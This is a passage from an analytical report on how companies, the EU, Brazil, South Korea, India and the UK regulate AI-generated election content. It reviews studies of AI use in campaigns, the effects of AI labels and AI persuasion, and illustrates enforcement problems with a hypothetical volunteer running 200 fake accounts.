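However, companies enforce their rules unevenly, and outsiders have trouble checking. Stanusch and colleagues point out that researchers can't inspect the decisions behind a chatbot's filters, so they have to infer them from its answers. Enforcement also depends on who breaks the rule. In 2024 Elon Musk, the owner of X, reposted the AI-made Harris parody without its parody label, although X prohibited deceptive synthetic media. X's employees are poorly placed to enforce its rules against him. Musk's companies also run Grok, so he controls both a tool for making videos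 and a network for spreading them.

Companies can change their rules at any time, so a consultant who builds a product on one company's model in the spring may find in September that the product breaks the company's terms. OpenAI publishes a log of changes to its usage policy going back to 2021, which is more than many companies offer. But no entry mentions campaigning or elections, even though OpenAI's campaign rules have changed substantially in that period, and the detailed definition of campaigning is in an article outside the policy.

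The objection about power over political speech is more serious, because it applies even when a company enforces its rules fairly. OpenAI's ban on bulk messaging stops honest campaigns as well as dishonest ones. A well-funded Senate campaign can instead hire writers, or engineers who run an open-weight model, but a school board candidate who wants ChatGPT to adapt one truthful leaflet for several neighbourhoods may have neither. OpenAI also reserves the right to exempt approved partners from some of its rules. Its published example concerns national security, but exempting only one political party would give that party an advantage.

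Platforms have even more influence over who can reach voters. Meta doesn't accept ads about state or local candidates and ballot measures in Washington state, so a candidate for the legislature there can't buy campaign ads on Facebook. Voters can't replace the people who set Meta's advertising policy the way they can replace legislators who write a bad election law.

Private rules are easiest to defend when they cover conduct a company can observe without judging a political argument, such as running 200 fake accounts or telling people to vote on the wrong day. Rules that require the company to decide whether an accusation against a candidate is true are harder to defend. Meta now leaves much of that judgment to Community Notes, which it introduced in 2025. Users write the notes, and Meta publishes one only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This reduces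 Meta's power over political claims, but in a close race, those contributors may not agree about a bribery allegation before election day.

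## How other countries assign responsibility

Several other countries require by law what American platforms and developers do voluntarily. Brazil requires platforms that sell political promotion to ask advertisers about AI use, and the European Union requires developers to mark what their models produce. Lawmakers there can also restrict political speech more than US courts would allow. Their laws therefore cover more of the people and companies behind a message, although they often don't cover unpaid volunteers either.

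### Paid political ads in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) has applied in full since October 10, 2025. It covers advertising by or for parties, candidates and officeholders, as well as advertising by anyone else that is "liable and designed" to influence a vote or a law. It divides responsibility along the chain from the person who wants the ad to the company that shows it:

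- The sponsor, on whose behalf the ad is made, must truthfully declare that it is political. The sponsor must also say who ultimately controls it and where the money came from.
- A service provider, such as an advertising agency, must ask for that declaration, keep records for seven years and pass the information on.
- The publisher, which can be a newspaper or a platform, must label the ad as political, name the sponsor and link to a notice with details such as the amount paid. If information is missing and nobody can supply it promptly, the publisher must not run the ad.

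If the volunteer in the worked example lived in Europe and paid a social network to promote some of the posts, the social network would have duties too, unlike under the FEC's rules. An authority could fine either of them up to 6% of annual income, budget or worldwide turnover. A fine of that size would be serious for a platform but trivial for most volunteers.

The regulation also bars most non-EU sponsors in the three months before a vote. In the last month before the vote, larger publishers generally have 48 hours to deal with a complaint about an ad's transparency. The regulation does not make false ads illegal, because it expressly excludes the content of ads from its rules.

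The regulation's targeting rules could limit AI-tailored advertising more than its labeling rules do. Advertisers may use personal data to choose who sees an online political ad only if the data came from that person and the person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. They may not profile people using sensitive data, such as religion or political opinions, even with consent. The notice must include whether AI helped to target or deliver the ad, but the regulation doesn't require disclosure that AI wrote it.

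It isn't clear whether a developer counts as a service provider. The regulation excludes "purely ancillary" services, such as computer services and graphic design, but only if they have no direct influence on an ad's content. A model that writes the ad directly influences its content, so a firm that sells AI-written campaign ads is probably a service provider. The developer of a general chatbot, however, can argue that it sells a writing tool and not political advertising.

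The volunteer's original 50,000 posts fall outside the transparency duties for much the same reason as in the United States. The duties don't apply to posts that a platform carries for free, unless someone else paid the user to make them. The regulation also exempts political opinions expressed in a personal capacity. Someone posting through 200 invented people would have trouble claiming that exemption, but doesn't need it to avoid the labeling requirement.

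Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political ads in the EU before the regulation took full effect, and Meta made the same decision in July 2025. Both companies blamed the burden and uncertainty of the new rules. *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, an encyclopaedia article, lists similar complaints from other critics, including complaints about the broad definition of political advertising and the lack of technical guidance before enforcement began.

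Their withdrawal undermines the regulation's purpose. A European campaign can still post on Facebook or YouTube, but it can't pay either company to run political ads, so there is no ad to label. This gives campaigns a reason to rely on unpaid posts, influencers and supporters. The regulation still covers influencers paid by a campaign, but the company running the platform may not know about the payment. New parties probably lose most, because they have few followers to repost their material.

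### What the AI Act requires of developers and users

The EU's AI Act deals with how content was made. Its transparency rules, in Article 50, have applied since August 2, 2026, according to the Baltic law firm COBALT. Developers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark AI-made text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Systems on the market by August had until December 2 to comply with the marking rule, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

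Users have separate duties. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, though evident satire needs only a lighter form of disclosure. A professional user who publishes AI-written text to inform people about matters of public interest must also disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. Breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

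This duty to label text comes closer to covering the volunteer's conduct than most US rules do. A campaign that sent 50,000 messages on a public issue would probably have to label them unless it paid someone to read them first, which would take 208 hours. But the Act exempts "personal non-professional activity" from its user duties, and an unpaid volunteer working alone would have a good argument for that exemption. If it applied, only the developer would have a duty, which is to mark the text, and the mark may not survive posting.

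### Whether a chatbot that writes campaign text is high-risk

The AI Act also requires developers of "high-risk" systems to assess and reduce risks, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight. The European Commission's *Recital 62*, part of the Act's official explanation, says this category should include systems "intended to be used to influence the outcome of an election" or how people vote. It excludes systems whose output people aren't directly exposed to, such as tools that organise a campaign's logistics.

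These duties were due to start in August 2026, but legislators postponed them to December 2, 2027, too late for France's presidential election that spring. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

A general chatbot probably doesn't become high-risk under the EU AI Act because somebody asks it for campaign text. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) bases classification on what the developer intended the system for, including how the company advertises it, and not on the system's actual effect on voters. The draft also excludes systems designed to write political slogans and messages, provided that a party reviews and delivers the text itself. If a specialised drafting tool is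 excluded, a general chatbot should be too.

The Commission's reasoning on this point is weak. Voters who read an AI-written slogan are reading the system's output, even if a party employee sent it. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission says that human involvement doesn't change a system's classification, yet here the party's review seems to matter a great deal. The practical distinction is easier to accept, because a person who delivers the text can also withhold it.

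The same draft classifies a chatbot built to persuade voters in conversation as high-risk. A service like Convos would probably be high-risk in Europe if its purpose was to win votes. An agent sold to campaigns for writing and posting messages without review would probably be high-risk too, since the draft treats linked components as one system. The volunteer's general-purpose agent is different because its developer didn't intend it for elections. A campaign that turns such an agent into a vote-winning product can take on the developer's duties, because the Act treats anyone who changes a system's purpose in this way as its provider.

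General chatbots can still fall into the category. *Intentionality Unlocked*, an analysis by the pro-democracy group EPD, points out that the draft excludes general-purpose systems with "sufficient safeguards" against influencing elections. A chatbot that readily tells people whom to vote for might therefore count as a voting advice tool, which is high-risk. EPD welcomes this but complains that the point is hard to find in the draft, which also doesn't explain what safeguards are enough. The Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

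### What the Digital Services Act adds

The Digital Services Act regulates the platforms that carry messages. As in the United States, a platform generally isn't liable for illegal posts it doesn't know about. But once it receives a sufficiently precise notice, it has to act promptly or risk losing that protection. If the volunteer's false claim about bribes were defamatory under national law, the targeted candidate could therefore use a notice to pressure the platform to act. In the United States, Section 230 would protect the platform even after it received a notice.

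Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million EU users must also assess and reduce risks to elections, including the risk that people exploit their services with fake or automated accounts. The volunteer's 200 accounts pose that risk even if everything they post is true. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for managing these risks poorly, but not for a single bad post.

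Stanusch and colleagues, who audited chatbots' election answers, explain that the Act fits chatbots poorly because its moderation rules cover content that users supply, while a chatbot writes its own. The Act can still apply to a chatbot built into a very large search engine, such as Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. In its 2024 election guidelines, the Commission told large platforms and search engines to address both the creation and the spread of AI-made content.

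This kind of supervision can come late, as it did in Romania's presidential election. In December 2024, the country's Constitutional Court annulled the first round after intelligence reports described a coordinated campaign on TikTok. Later that month, more than three weeks after people had voted, the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over election risks that the platform already had a duty to manage.

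### Brazil's electoral court

Brazil imposes more direct duties on AI companies than the EU does. Its electoral court, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, both writes detailed campaign rules and decides cases under them. A speaker quoted in the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026) said this arrangement had let the court respond to technology faster than ordinary legislation would allow. The arrangement also gives one institution a great deal of power over political speech.

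The court first adopted AI rules for the 2024 local elections. MundoCoop, a trade publication, describes an absolute ban on deepfakes, whether they favour or harm a candidate. The ban covers synthetic audio and video that create or change a person's image or voice, even if the person is dead or fictitious. Campaigns also may not simulate a conversation with the candidate or another apparently real person. The chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips would have been illegal in Brazil even if it had announced that it was a bot.

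The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), adopted unanimously in March, extended these rules for the October general election. It assigns different duties to the different parties involved.

In Brazil, whoever is responsible for an election ad must label synthetic images and sound, saying that the content was fabricated or manipulated and naming the technology. Under a separate Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (2026) resolution, AI content that breaks the rules counts as misuse of the media and, depending on the circumstances, abuse of power. Besides risking a fine, a candidate can lose their registration or, after the election, their seat because of such a finding.

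Platforms must immediately remove AI content that lacks a required label or breaks one of the bans, sometimes without a court order. If they don't, they can be jointly liable with the people who posted it. The same applies if they leave up substantially equivalent copies of a post they know the court has ordered removed. This rule suits AI-made material because a model can reword a banned post in seconds, but platforms have to decide how much rewording makes a new post.

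In Brazil, AI providers may not rank or recommend candidates, express an opinion about them or favour one of them, even if the user asks. They also may not create sexual images of candidates or ads that amount to political violence against women. A chatbot can presumably still compare two candidates' tax plans, but it may not say which plan is better, at least if the answer implies a preference. The ban therefore covers useful advice as well as manipulation.

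Two other provisions would be unusual in American law. From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, nobody may publish or repost new AI-made content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure, even if it is labeled. A judge may also reverse the burden of proof if digital manipulation would be too hard for the person complaining to prove. The accused must then explain how and when they used AI and show that the information is true.

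The volunteer would be in more trouble in Brazil than in the United States or the EU. The court's bulletin quotes the same speaker as saying that boosting content with chatbots or robots is completely prohibited, whether it is true or false. A court can order the removal of fake or automated accounts that repeatedly commit election crimes or spread plainly false claims threatening the integrity of the election. A single false claim about one candidate might not justify removal. But the resolution protects the free expression of voters who are "identified or identifiable", and Brazil's constitution forbids anonymous speech, so the volunteer couldn't rely on anything like *McIntyre*.

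Brazilian law also covers people who make a fake without publishing it. The resolution repeats a criminal provision against anyone who "produces, offers or sells" a video with false content about parties or candidates. This provision might not have covered Paul Carpenter's fake Biden recording, which was audio, but a person who made a similar video for a consultant could face charges along with the consultant.

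In August 2026, during the campaign, Brazil's Tribunal Superior Eleitoral enforced the labelling rule against a video that showed realistic synthetic images of public figures without an AI label. The court did not decide whether the video's political message was fair. It reasoned that the missing label made the dispute about compulsory transparency rather than protected political criticism. It found an interim order justified because the video also carried a negative campaign message, which made voters more likely to be confused. A US candidate with a defamation claim would almost never get such an order before an election.

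The decision also leaves some doubt about how the rules interact. If every deepfake of a candidate is illegal, labeling one doesn't make it legal, and the 72-hour ban adds little for audio and video. Yet the court's reasoning in August relied on the missing label. A cautious campaign would avoid realistic AI video of its opponents.

The ban on voting recommendations is easier to test. *Boca de IA* (2026), a series by the Brazilian research institute ITS Rio, asked AI systems whom to vote for, first in March, before the ban took effect, and again in May. Comparing the two rounds can show whether the answers changed, but model updates unrelated to the ban could also explain a change.

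### South Korea, India and the United Kingdom

In the 90 days before a vote, South Korea bans election campaigning with AI-made audio, images or video that is hard to tell from reality. The National Assembly passed the ban in December 2023. It applies to anyone who makes, edits, distributes or posts such material, even if they label it as AI-made. The penalty is up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won, roughly $7,000 to $35,000. Before the 90-day period, campaign deepfakes are legal if they carry an AI label.

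South Korea's deepfake ban applies even if the deepfake harms no one. In the 2022 presidential race, Yoon Suk Yeol's campaign used an AI version of him to answer voters' questions. He had agreed to it and voters knew it was AI, but a campaign that did the same now in the last 90 days before an election would break the law. The ban doesn't cover plain text, so the volunteer's posts would fall under the older offence of publishing false facts about a candidate. That offence requires intent, but Korean courts can find intent when a person recognised that a claim might be false and accepted the risk. Someone who published 50,000 chatbot messages without reading them would be easier to hold responsible under that test than under the actual malice standard.

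South Korea's National Election Commission counted 388 illegal deepfake posts before the April 2024 general election and about 10,500 before the June 2025 presidential election. In most cases, it asked for the posts to be removed. The number may have risen because people made more deepfakes, because officials got better at finding them, or both. The counts show that the threat of prison didn't stop people from posting deepfakes, and that a regulator can process thousands of cases during one campaign if it doesn't try to prosecute each one.

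In India, the election authority regulates campaigns, and the internet regulator regulates platforms and AI tools. Since October 2025 the Election Commission of India has told parties and candidates to put an AI label on synthetic campaign material. The label must fill at least 10% of the visible area, or the first 10% of an audio recording. Parties and candidates must also name whoever is responsible for the content, keep records of how they made it and remove misleading fakes from their accounts within three hours of learning about them. That deadline leaves little time to decide whether a video is satire. Separate national rules, in force since February 2026, require platforms and AI tools to label realistic synthetic audio and images, but don't cover ordinary text. Large platforms must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and check the answers. A platform that knowingly ignores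 violations can lose its protection from liability for users' posts.

The United Kingdom's digital imprint rule, in force since November 2023, doesn't mention AI. An imprint, the British version of a disclaimer, gives the name and address of the promoter (the person who causes the material to be published) and of anyone they act for. Anyone who pays to advertise political material online needs one. Candidates, parties and registered campaigners also need one on unpaid election material, which closes part of the gap the FEC left in 2006. The volunteer is none of these, so needs no imprint, and a supporter who shares a post with its imprint intact doesn't have to add another. Leaving out a required imprint can lead to a fine, and either the police or the Electoral Commission may enforce the rule, depending on the type of campaign.

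### What the comparison shows

| Country or law | Who is liable | Trigger | Penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, political advertising regulation | Sponsors, service providers and publishers | A paid political ad without the required information, or unlawful targeting | Up to 6% of annual income, budget or turnover for transparency breaches | National authorities |
| EU, AI Act, Article 50 | Developers and professional users | Unmarked AI output, or an undisclosed deepfake or public-interest text | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Mainly national authorities |
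| EU, Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines | Failure to assess and reduce election risks | Up to 6% of turnover | European Commission |
| Brazil | Candidates, other advertisers, platforms and AI providers | A deepfake, a missing AI label, a late AI post or a chatbot's voting advice | Removal, fines, or loss of candidacy or office | Electoral courts |
| South Korea | Anyone who makes or spreads a campaign deepfake | Realistic AI media within 90 days of a vote | Up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won | Election commission, police and prosecutors |
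| India | Parties, candidates, platforms and AI tools | Unlabelled synthetic media | Removal; platforms can lose legal protection | Election commission and national government |
| United Kingdom | Promoters and those they act for | Political material without a required imprint | A fine | Police and Electoral Commission |

US courts would probably reject the strictest of these rules. South Korea's ban covers harmless and labelled deepfakes, so it restricts far more speech than the California law that Judge Mendez struck down. Brazil's ban on chatbot opinions would prevent readers from getting political advice they asked for. Brazil's 72-hour rule has a better justification, but it would be hard to defend when applied to labelled content. A US court also couldn't order a speaker to prove that a claim about a candidate was true. In *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986), the Supreme Court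 held that a person suing a newspaper over a statement on a matter of public concern must prove the statement false.

In the United States, Section 230 would block a rule like Brazil's that makes platforms jointly liable for users' posts. Courts might also reject a version of the EU's duties on publishers, even though those duties only require information about paid ads. In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), a federal appeals court barred Maryland from requiring news sites to publish and keep records about the political ads they carried. The British rule on unpaid posts by candidates and parties would be easier to adopt, because it resembles the disclaimers that the Supreme Court upheld in *Citizens United* and does not cover ordinary supporters.

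The evidence that these systems can act quickly is much stronger than the evidence that they make elections fairer. South Korea's figures include only the posts that officials found, not those they missed or prevented. Brazil's August decision shows that a court can intervene during a campaign, but one order provides little evidence about what other campaigns decided not to publish. The clearest effect in the EU so far is that two of the largest sellers of online advertising stopped selling political ads. The EU's high-risk rules haven't yet applied to any election.

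## What measurements show about use, disclosure and persuasion

Several research groups have measured how much AI content American campaigns publish and how often they label it. Others have run experiments on whether such content changes voters' minds. These studies help show how much of the problem the rules reach, although none is a controlled test of a law.

### How much AI content candidates publish

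In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber of the University of Washington compiled a list of 12,977 candidates who ran for Congress, governor, state attorney general, state legislature or mayor between 2023 and 2025. They collected text and images from campaign websites, X accounts and emails. They couldn't find a website or account for many of the candidates, so they calculated an overall AI score for only 7,144.

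The team ran the text through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and counted any text it classed as AI-written or mixed. For images, the team used GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model.

| Source | Texts checked | Detected as AI | Images checked | Detected as AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign websites | 12,206 | 7.5% | 464 | 10.5% |
| X posts | 15,714 | 8.2% | 104,098 | 6.1% |
| Emails | 2,076 | 3.7% | None | None |
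| All | 29,996 | 7.6% | 104,562 | 6.1% |

The high figure for website images means little, because the team collected those images only from candidates whose text it had already flagged.

Gueorguieva and colleagues treat their estimates as a lower bound on real use. That is plausible for text, since independent evaluations have found that Pangram rarely flags human writing, but doubtful for images. The team tested GPT-5.4-mini on 340 images, half of them AI-made. AI images that the model missed made up 16.5% of the test set, and real images that it wrongly flagged made up 5.2%. Because only half of the images were real, the model wrongly flagged about one real image in ten. That rate must have been lower on the candidates' own images, since the model flagged only 6.1% of them, but many of those flagged may still have been ordinary photographs.

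The average AI score rose significantly between 2024 and 2025 in races for the US House and for state legislatures. The House figure for 2025 comes from a few special elections, so the rise in state races is better evidence. Challengers used more AI than incumbents, whose scores were about 20% lower. This may be because incumbents have more staff, but the study didn't test that.

Hardly any candidates disclosed using AI. The team searched the text of the campaign websites and found one statement that a site contained AI-made content. It also examined 505 randomly chosen X posts with images that the model had flagged, and neither the candidates nor X had labeled any of them as AI. Not all of these posts were violations, because some of the images were probably real and few state laws require a label on an AI picture of a flag or a sunrise.

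Spending reports didn't reliably identify which candidates used AI content either. The team found 129 candidates who had reported paying for AI tools, but its detectors found no AI content from 48% of them. Elsewhere, the study gives the share with some AI content as 54%, which brings the total to 102%. The kinds of tools they bought explain much of the mismatch. The most common, Prompt.io and CallTime AI, help campaigns contact voters and donors, and only four of the candidates had paid for a tool that makes images, audio or graphics.

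### Whether state laws changed what candidates published

Gueorguieva and colleagues then tested whether candidates published less AI content once their state had a law on AI in elections. They compared candidates in the same state before and after its law took effect, and used candidates in other states in the same years to account for the national rise in AI use. They also adjusted for party, incumbency, funding and the partisan lean of the district.

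| Office | Estimated difference in AI content under a law | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All offices | -0.018 | -0.059 to 0.023 |
| Federal | -0.035 | -0.064 to -0.005 |
| State | -0.026 | -0.076 to 0.024 |
| Municipal | +0.010 | -0.061 to 0.081 |

The differences are in units of a transformed AI score. An interval that includes zero is compatible with no difference, so only the federal result is a measurable reduction, and it is small. The federal and state intervals overlap so much that the study can't show that the laws affected only one group. State laws may not apply to federal candidates, so compliance is not the obvious explanation for the federal reduction.

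The overall result doesn't prove that the laws fail, because most of them cover only realistic, deceptive depictions. A candidate who uses a chatbot to write a website's "About" page doesn't violate them. A law could prevent every deepfake in a state and barely change this measure. The study also left out video, the only medium Texas's ban covers and the one most likely to contain a deepfake of an opponent.

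Web pages rarely show when a campaign wrote them, so Gueorguieva and colleagues treated all of a website's text as subject to the law, even in states where the law applies only for the last 90 days before an election. Their paper also lists California's AB 2839 among the laws in force, although a federal judge had blocked most of it a month before the 2024 election. Errors by the detectors would make any real difference even harder to see. The researchers therefore describe their results as differences between candidates, not as evidence of what the laws caused.

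### Spending on AI ads in 2026

That study doesn't cover television and online video ads, but the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, has counted them. Its first count, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), found at least $19.7 million of spending on AI ads by late May. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) identified 164 ads and just under $80 million of spending by early September. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that the total had passed $137 million for 220 ads by October 11, compared with less than $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle. After the election, Deck (2026) reported a final figure from the journalism institute Poynter in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

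*The AI Election Ad Surge* (2026), an industry opinion piece by Divya Sridhar, cites forecasts of $10.4 billion to $10.8 billion for all political advertising in the cycle, which would make the final sum for AI ads a little under 2% of the total.

These totals mostly measure spending on showing the ads, not on making them. An ad can count in full even if AI supplied only one shot of a handshake. An ad from Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas used AI far more heavily, showing an AI-made James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a speech about God and gender that he never gave. The count also misses unpaid posts, like the volunteer's, and ads whose AI content nobody noticed.

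Republican advertisers paid for 81% of the ads in the October count and Democratic advertisers for 12%, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). A labeling rule that applied equally to both parties would therefore have affected Republicans much more in 2026. This helps explain why such a rule could be hard to pass, though it doesn't make the rule unfair.

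Of those ads, 27% carried an AI label. The true share is probably lower, because the researchers found some of the AI ads by searching for labels. In September, unlabelled ads made up 69% of the ads but 78% of the spending, so more was spent on the average unlabelled ad than on the average labelled one.

### What AI labels do to trust and persuasion

Campaigns have a reason to leave AI labels off. In an experiment by Matthew Dempsey (2026), cited by Gueorguieva and colleagues, voters who saw an AI label on campaign material considered the candidate less authentic and less trustworthy. The American Association of Political Consultants found that an AI label at the end of an ad reduced trust even when everything else in the ad was the same, according to Campaigns & Elections. In a 2024 experiment at New York University, Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues found that labels on attack ads hurt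 the candidate who ran the ad.

Voters may trust the sponsor less and still believe the message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the text, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it. The arguments moved opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points. The labels made no significant difference to how persuasive the arguments were, although nearly everyone who saw a label believed it.

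Deepfakes can influence people even after they are warned that the content is fake. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) showed people deepfake videos of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many participants still relied on the confession after an explicit warning that the video was fake, including some who believed the warning. A researcher quoted by The Express Tribune (2026) likewise said that labels don't stop false ads from persuading voters.

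A label therefore does more to penalise the sponsor than to protect the target. In court, a state can fairly argue that a label gives voters information they want, but the experiments make it harder to argue that a label prevents the harm a deepfake does. They also weaken the case for the many state laws that treat a label as a complete defence.

The public's dislike of deceptive AI does little by itself to deter campaigns from using it. In a poll by the consultants' foundation that Greenwood describes, 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable for a campaign to fake a video of an opponent saying something they never said. But Andreas Jungherr and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2026), ran three studies with more than 7,600 Americans and found no significant drop in support for a party that had used AI deceptively. Participants wanted stricter regulation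 instead.

### What a conversation does and what mass messages do

Most of the striking results about AI persuasion come from conversations. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans chat with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, 2025). The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the measured effect of video ads in earlier presidential races. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the effect on opposing voters was about 10 points.

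The models persuaded mainly by offering facts and evidence, some of it wrong. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, examined this further by testing 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain across 707 political issues. Packing an answer with factual claims made it more persuasive, while tailoring it to the individual added less than one percentage point on average. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A user who tells a model to be as convincing as possible may therefore get more false claims without asking for them.

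Hackenburg and colleagues also compared conversing with a model to reading a single 200-word message it wrote. The conversation was 41% more persuasive with one model and 52% more persuasive with another, and more than a third of its effect remained after a month. Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2025) had found little advantage for conversation or tailoring in two smaller experiments. Hackenburg's British study is stronger evidence because it was larger, but even in that study a single message had most of the persuasive effect of a conversation.

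The volunteer's 50,000 messages may be less persuasive than these results suggest, because participants in the experiments were paid to read the message or talk to the model, whereas a voter can scroll past a post. Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this. In two experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign ads. The researchers estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting voters to pay attention, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaigning. But a campaign can reach millions of people with television ads far more easily than it can get them to talk to a chatbot.

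In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue more broadly for scepticism, pointing out that the predicted AI disasters didn't happen in the 2024 elections and that mass persuasion rarely works, whatever the technology. They cite a review of 40 field experiments by Kalla and David Broockman, which found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Nine new experiments by the same researchers gave the same average. Another team removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates.

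This evidence is the best guide to what mass-produced posts do, because it comes from real campaigns. The volunteer's messages would have to compete with everything else voters see, and many readers would already have made up their minds. Since tailoring adds little, 50,000 versions may be hardly more persuasive than one good version that reaches the same people.

The argument is weaker for primaries and ballot measure campaigns, where voters can't simply follow their party and Kalla and Broockman did find effects. An average of zero also doesn't rule out harm from one unusually damaging lie. Simon and Altay published their review before the AI ads of 2026 and the larger conversation experiments. Vikki Goodwin and Rebecca Cooke both won in November after their opponents posted AI videos of them, but two results can't show whether the videos lost them votes.

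Campaigns have only begun to use AI for conversations with voters at scale. In April 2026 a Republican operative told Axios that AI agents that phone voters and try to persuade them were still to come (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026). Text services such as Convos already existed. The main experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so today's models may be more persuasive, but voters still have to be willing to talk to them.

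Some harms don't depend on changing anyone's political opinion. A false polling date can cause a candidate's loyal supporter to miss the vote, and a bribery accusation can damage a reputation long after the election. Evidence that mass messages rarely change votes is therefore a reason for caution about broad bans, but not an argument against defamation law or rules on false voting information.

### What volume does to enforcement

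**Detection.** If the AI agent published all 50,000 posts in ten hours, it posted more than once a second, and a platform can notice that rate without reading the posts. An outside investigator may have only the text. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human writing would flag 50,000 of 5 million genuine posts about the election, as many as the volunteer published. Short posts are even harder to classify, and Gueorguieva and colleagues had to discard every text under 70 tokens.

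A detector also can't identify which posts are false, but a regulator wouldn't have to read them all. One person could read a random sample of 400 posts in 100 minutes and estimate the share containing the false claim to within about five percentage points. That would be enough to decide whether to open an investigation, but not to prove what any particular unread post said.

The targeted candidate has to connect the accounts to the volunteer, usually through records that the platforms hold. If the accounts are spread over four networks, the candidate needs four sets of requests, and each company may have only a disposable email address. A request that names all 200 accounts could also unmask a few real supporters who had only copied the messages by hand.

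In professional campaigns, Sridhar warns, AI can turn one approved ad into hundreds of versions for different audiences, and information about the sponsor and the use of AI can get lost as the ad passes between agencies, AI companies and platforms. Paying people to post can also make responsibility harder to enforce. Adam Silver, who chairs California's campaign regulator, explained in August 2026 that the regulator couldn't penalise either a paid influencer who left out the required notice of payment or the committee that paid them. It could act only if the committee had failed to tell the influencer about the requirement. A bill then before the legislature, AB 1130, would have let it pursue both.

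**Counting violations.** Penalties written for a few ads give strange results when there are thousands. Suppose that each of the 50,000 posts included an unlabelled fake picture of the candidate taking a bribe, and that a state's deepfake law applied to it. The summary of state laws by Gueorguieva and colleagues lists several ways of setting the penalty:

- Utah allows up to $1,000 per violation, the same amount as California's failed AB 410, so the maximum would again reach $50 million if a court counted every post.
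- New Mexico also allows up to $1,000 per violation but caps the total at $20,000. If the court imposed the maximum for each post, everything after the twentieth would be free.
- Colorado's $100 minimum for unpromoted deepfakes would come to at least $5 million if each post counted.
- Arizona can impose a penalty for each day that a person distributes the deepfake without a label, so the number of posts may not matter.

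A $50 million fine would be pointless against a volunteer who couldn't pay it, and a court might find it unconstitutionally excessive. A low cap might not deter a well-funded group, which could treat $20,000 as a business expense. Basing the penalty on the number of days, or on how many people saw the material, would avoid both problems better than basing it on the number of posts.

The volume of messages helps the volunteer most when liability depends on what a person knew about a particular statement. The 50,000 messages might include accurate criticism, insults that count as opinion and dozens of versions of the bribery claim. The speed of posting would support the volunteer's defence of not having read them.

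The volunteer's instructions to the model are much better evidence than the posts, because one prompt telling it to invent a scandal could establish that the volunteer knew the story was false in every post that repeated it. Rules about the operation as a whole are easier to enforce at this scale, because a prosecutor has to prove only one plan to show that the volunteer deliberately posed as 200 people, however many posts the agent wrote.
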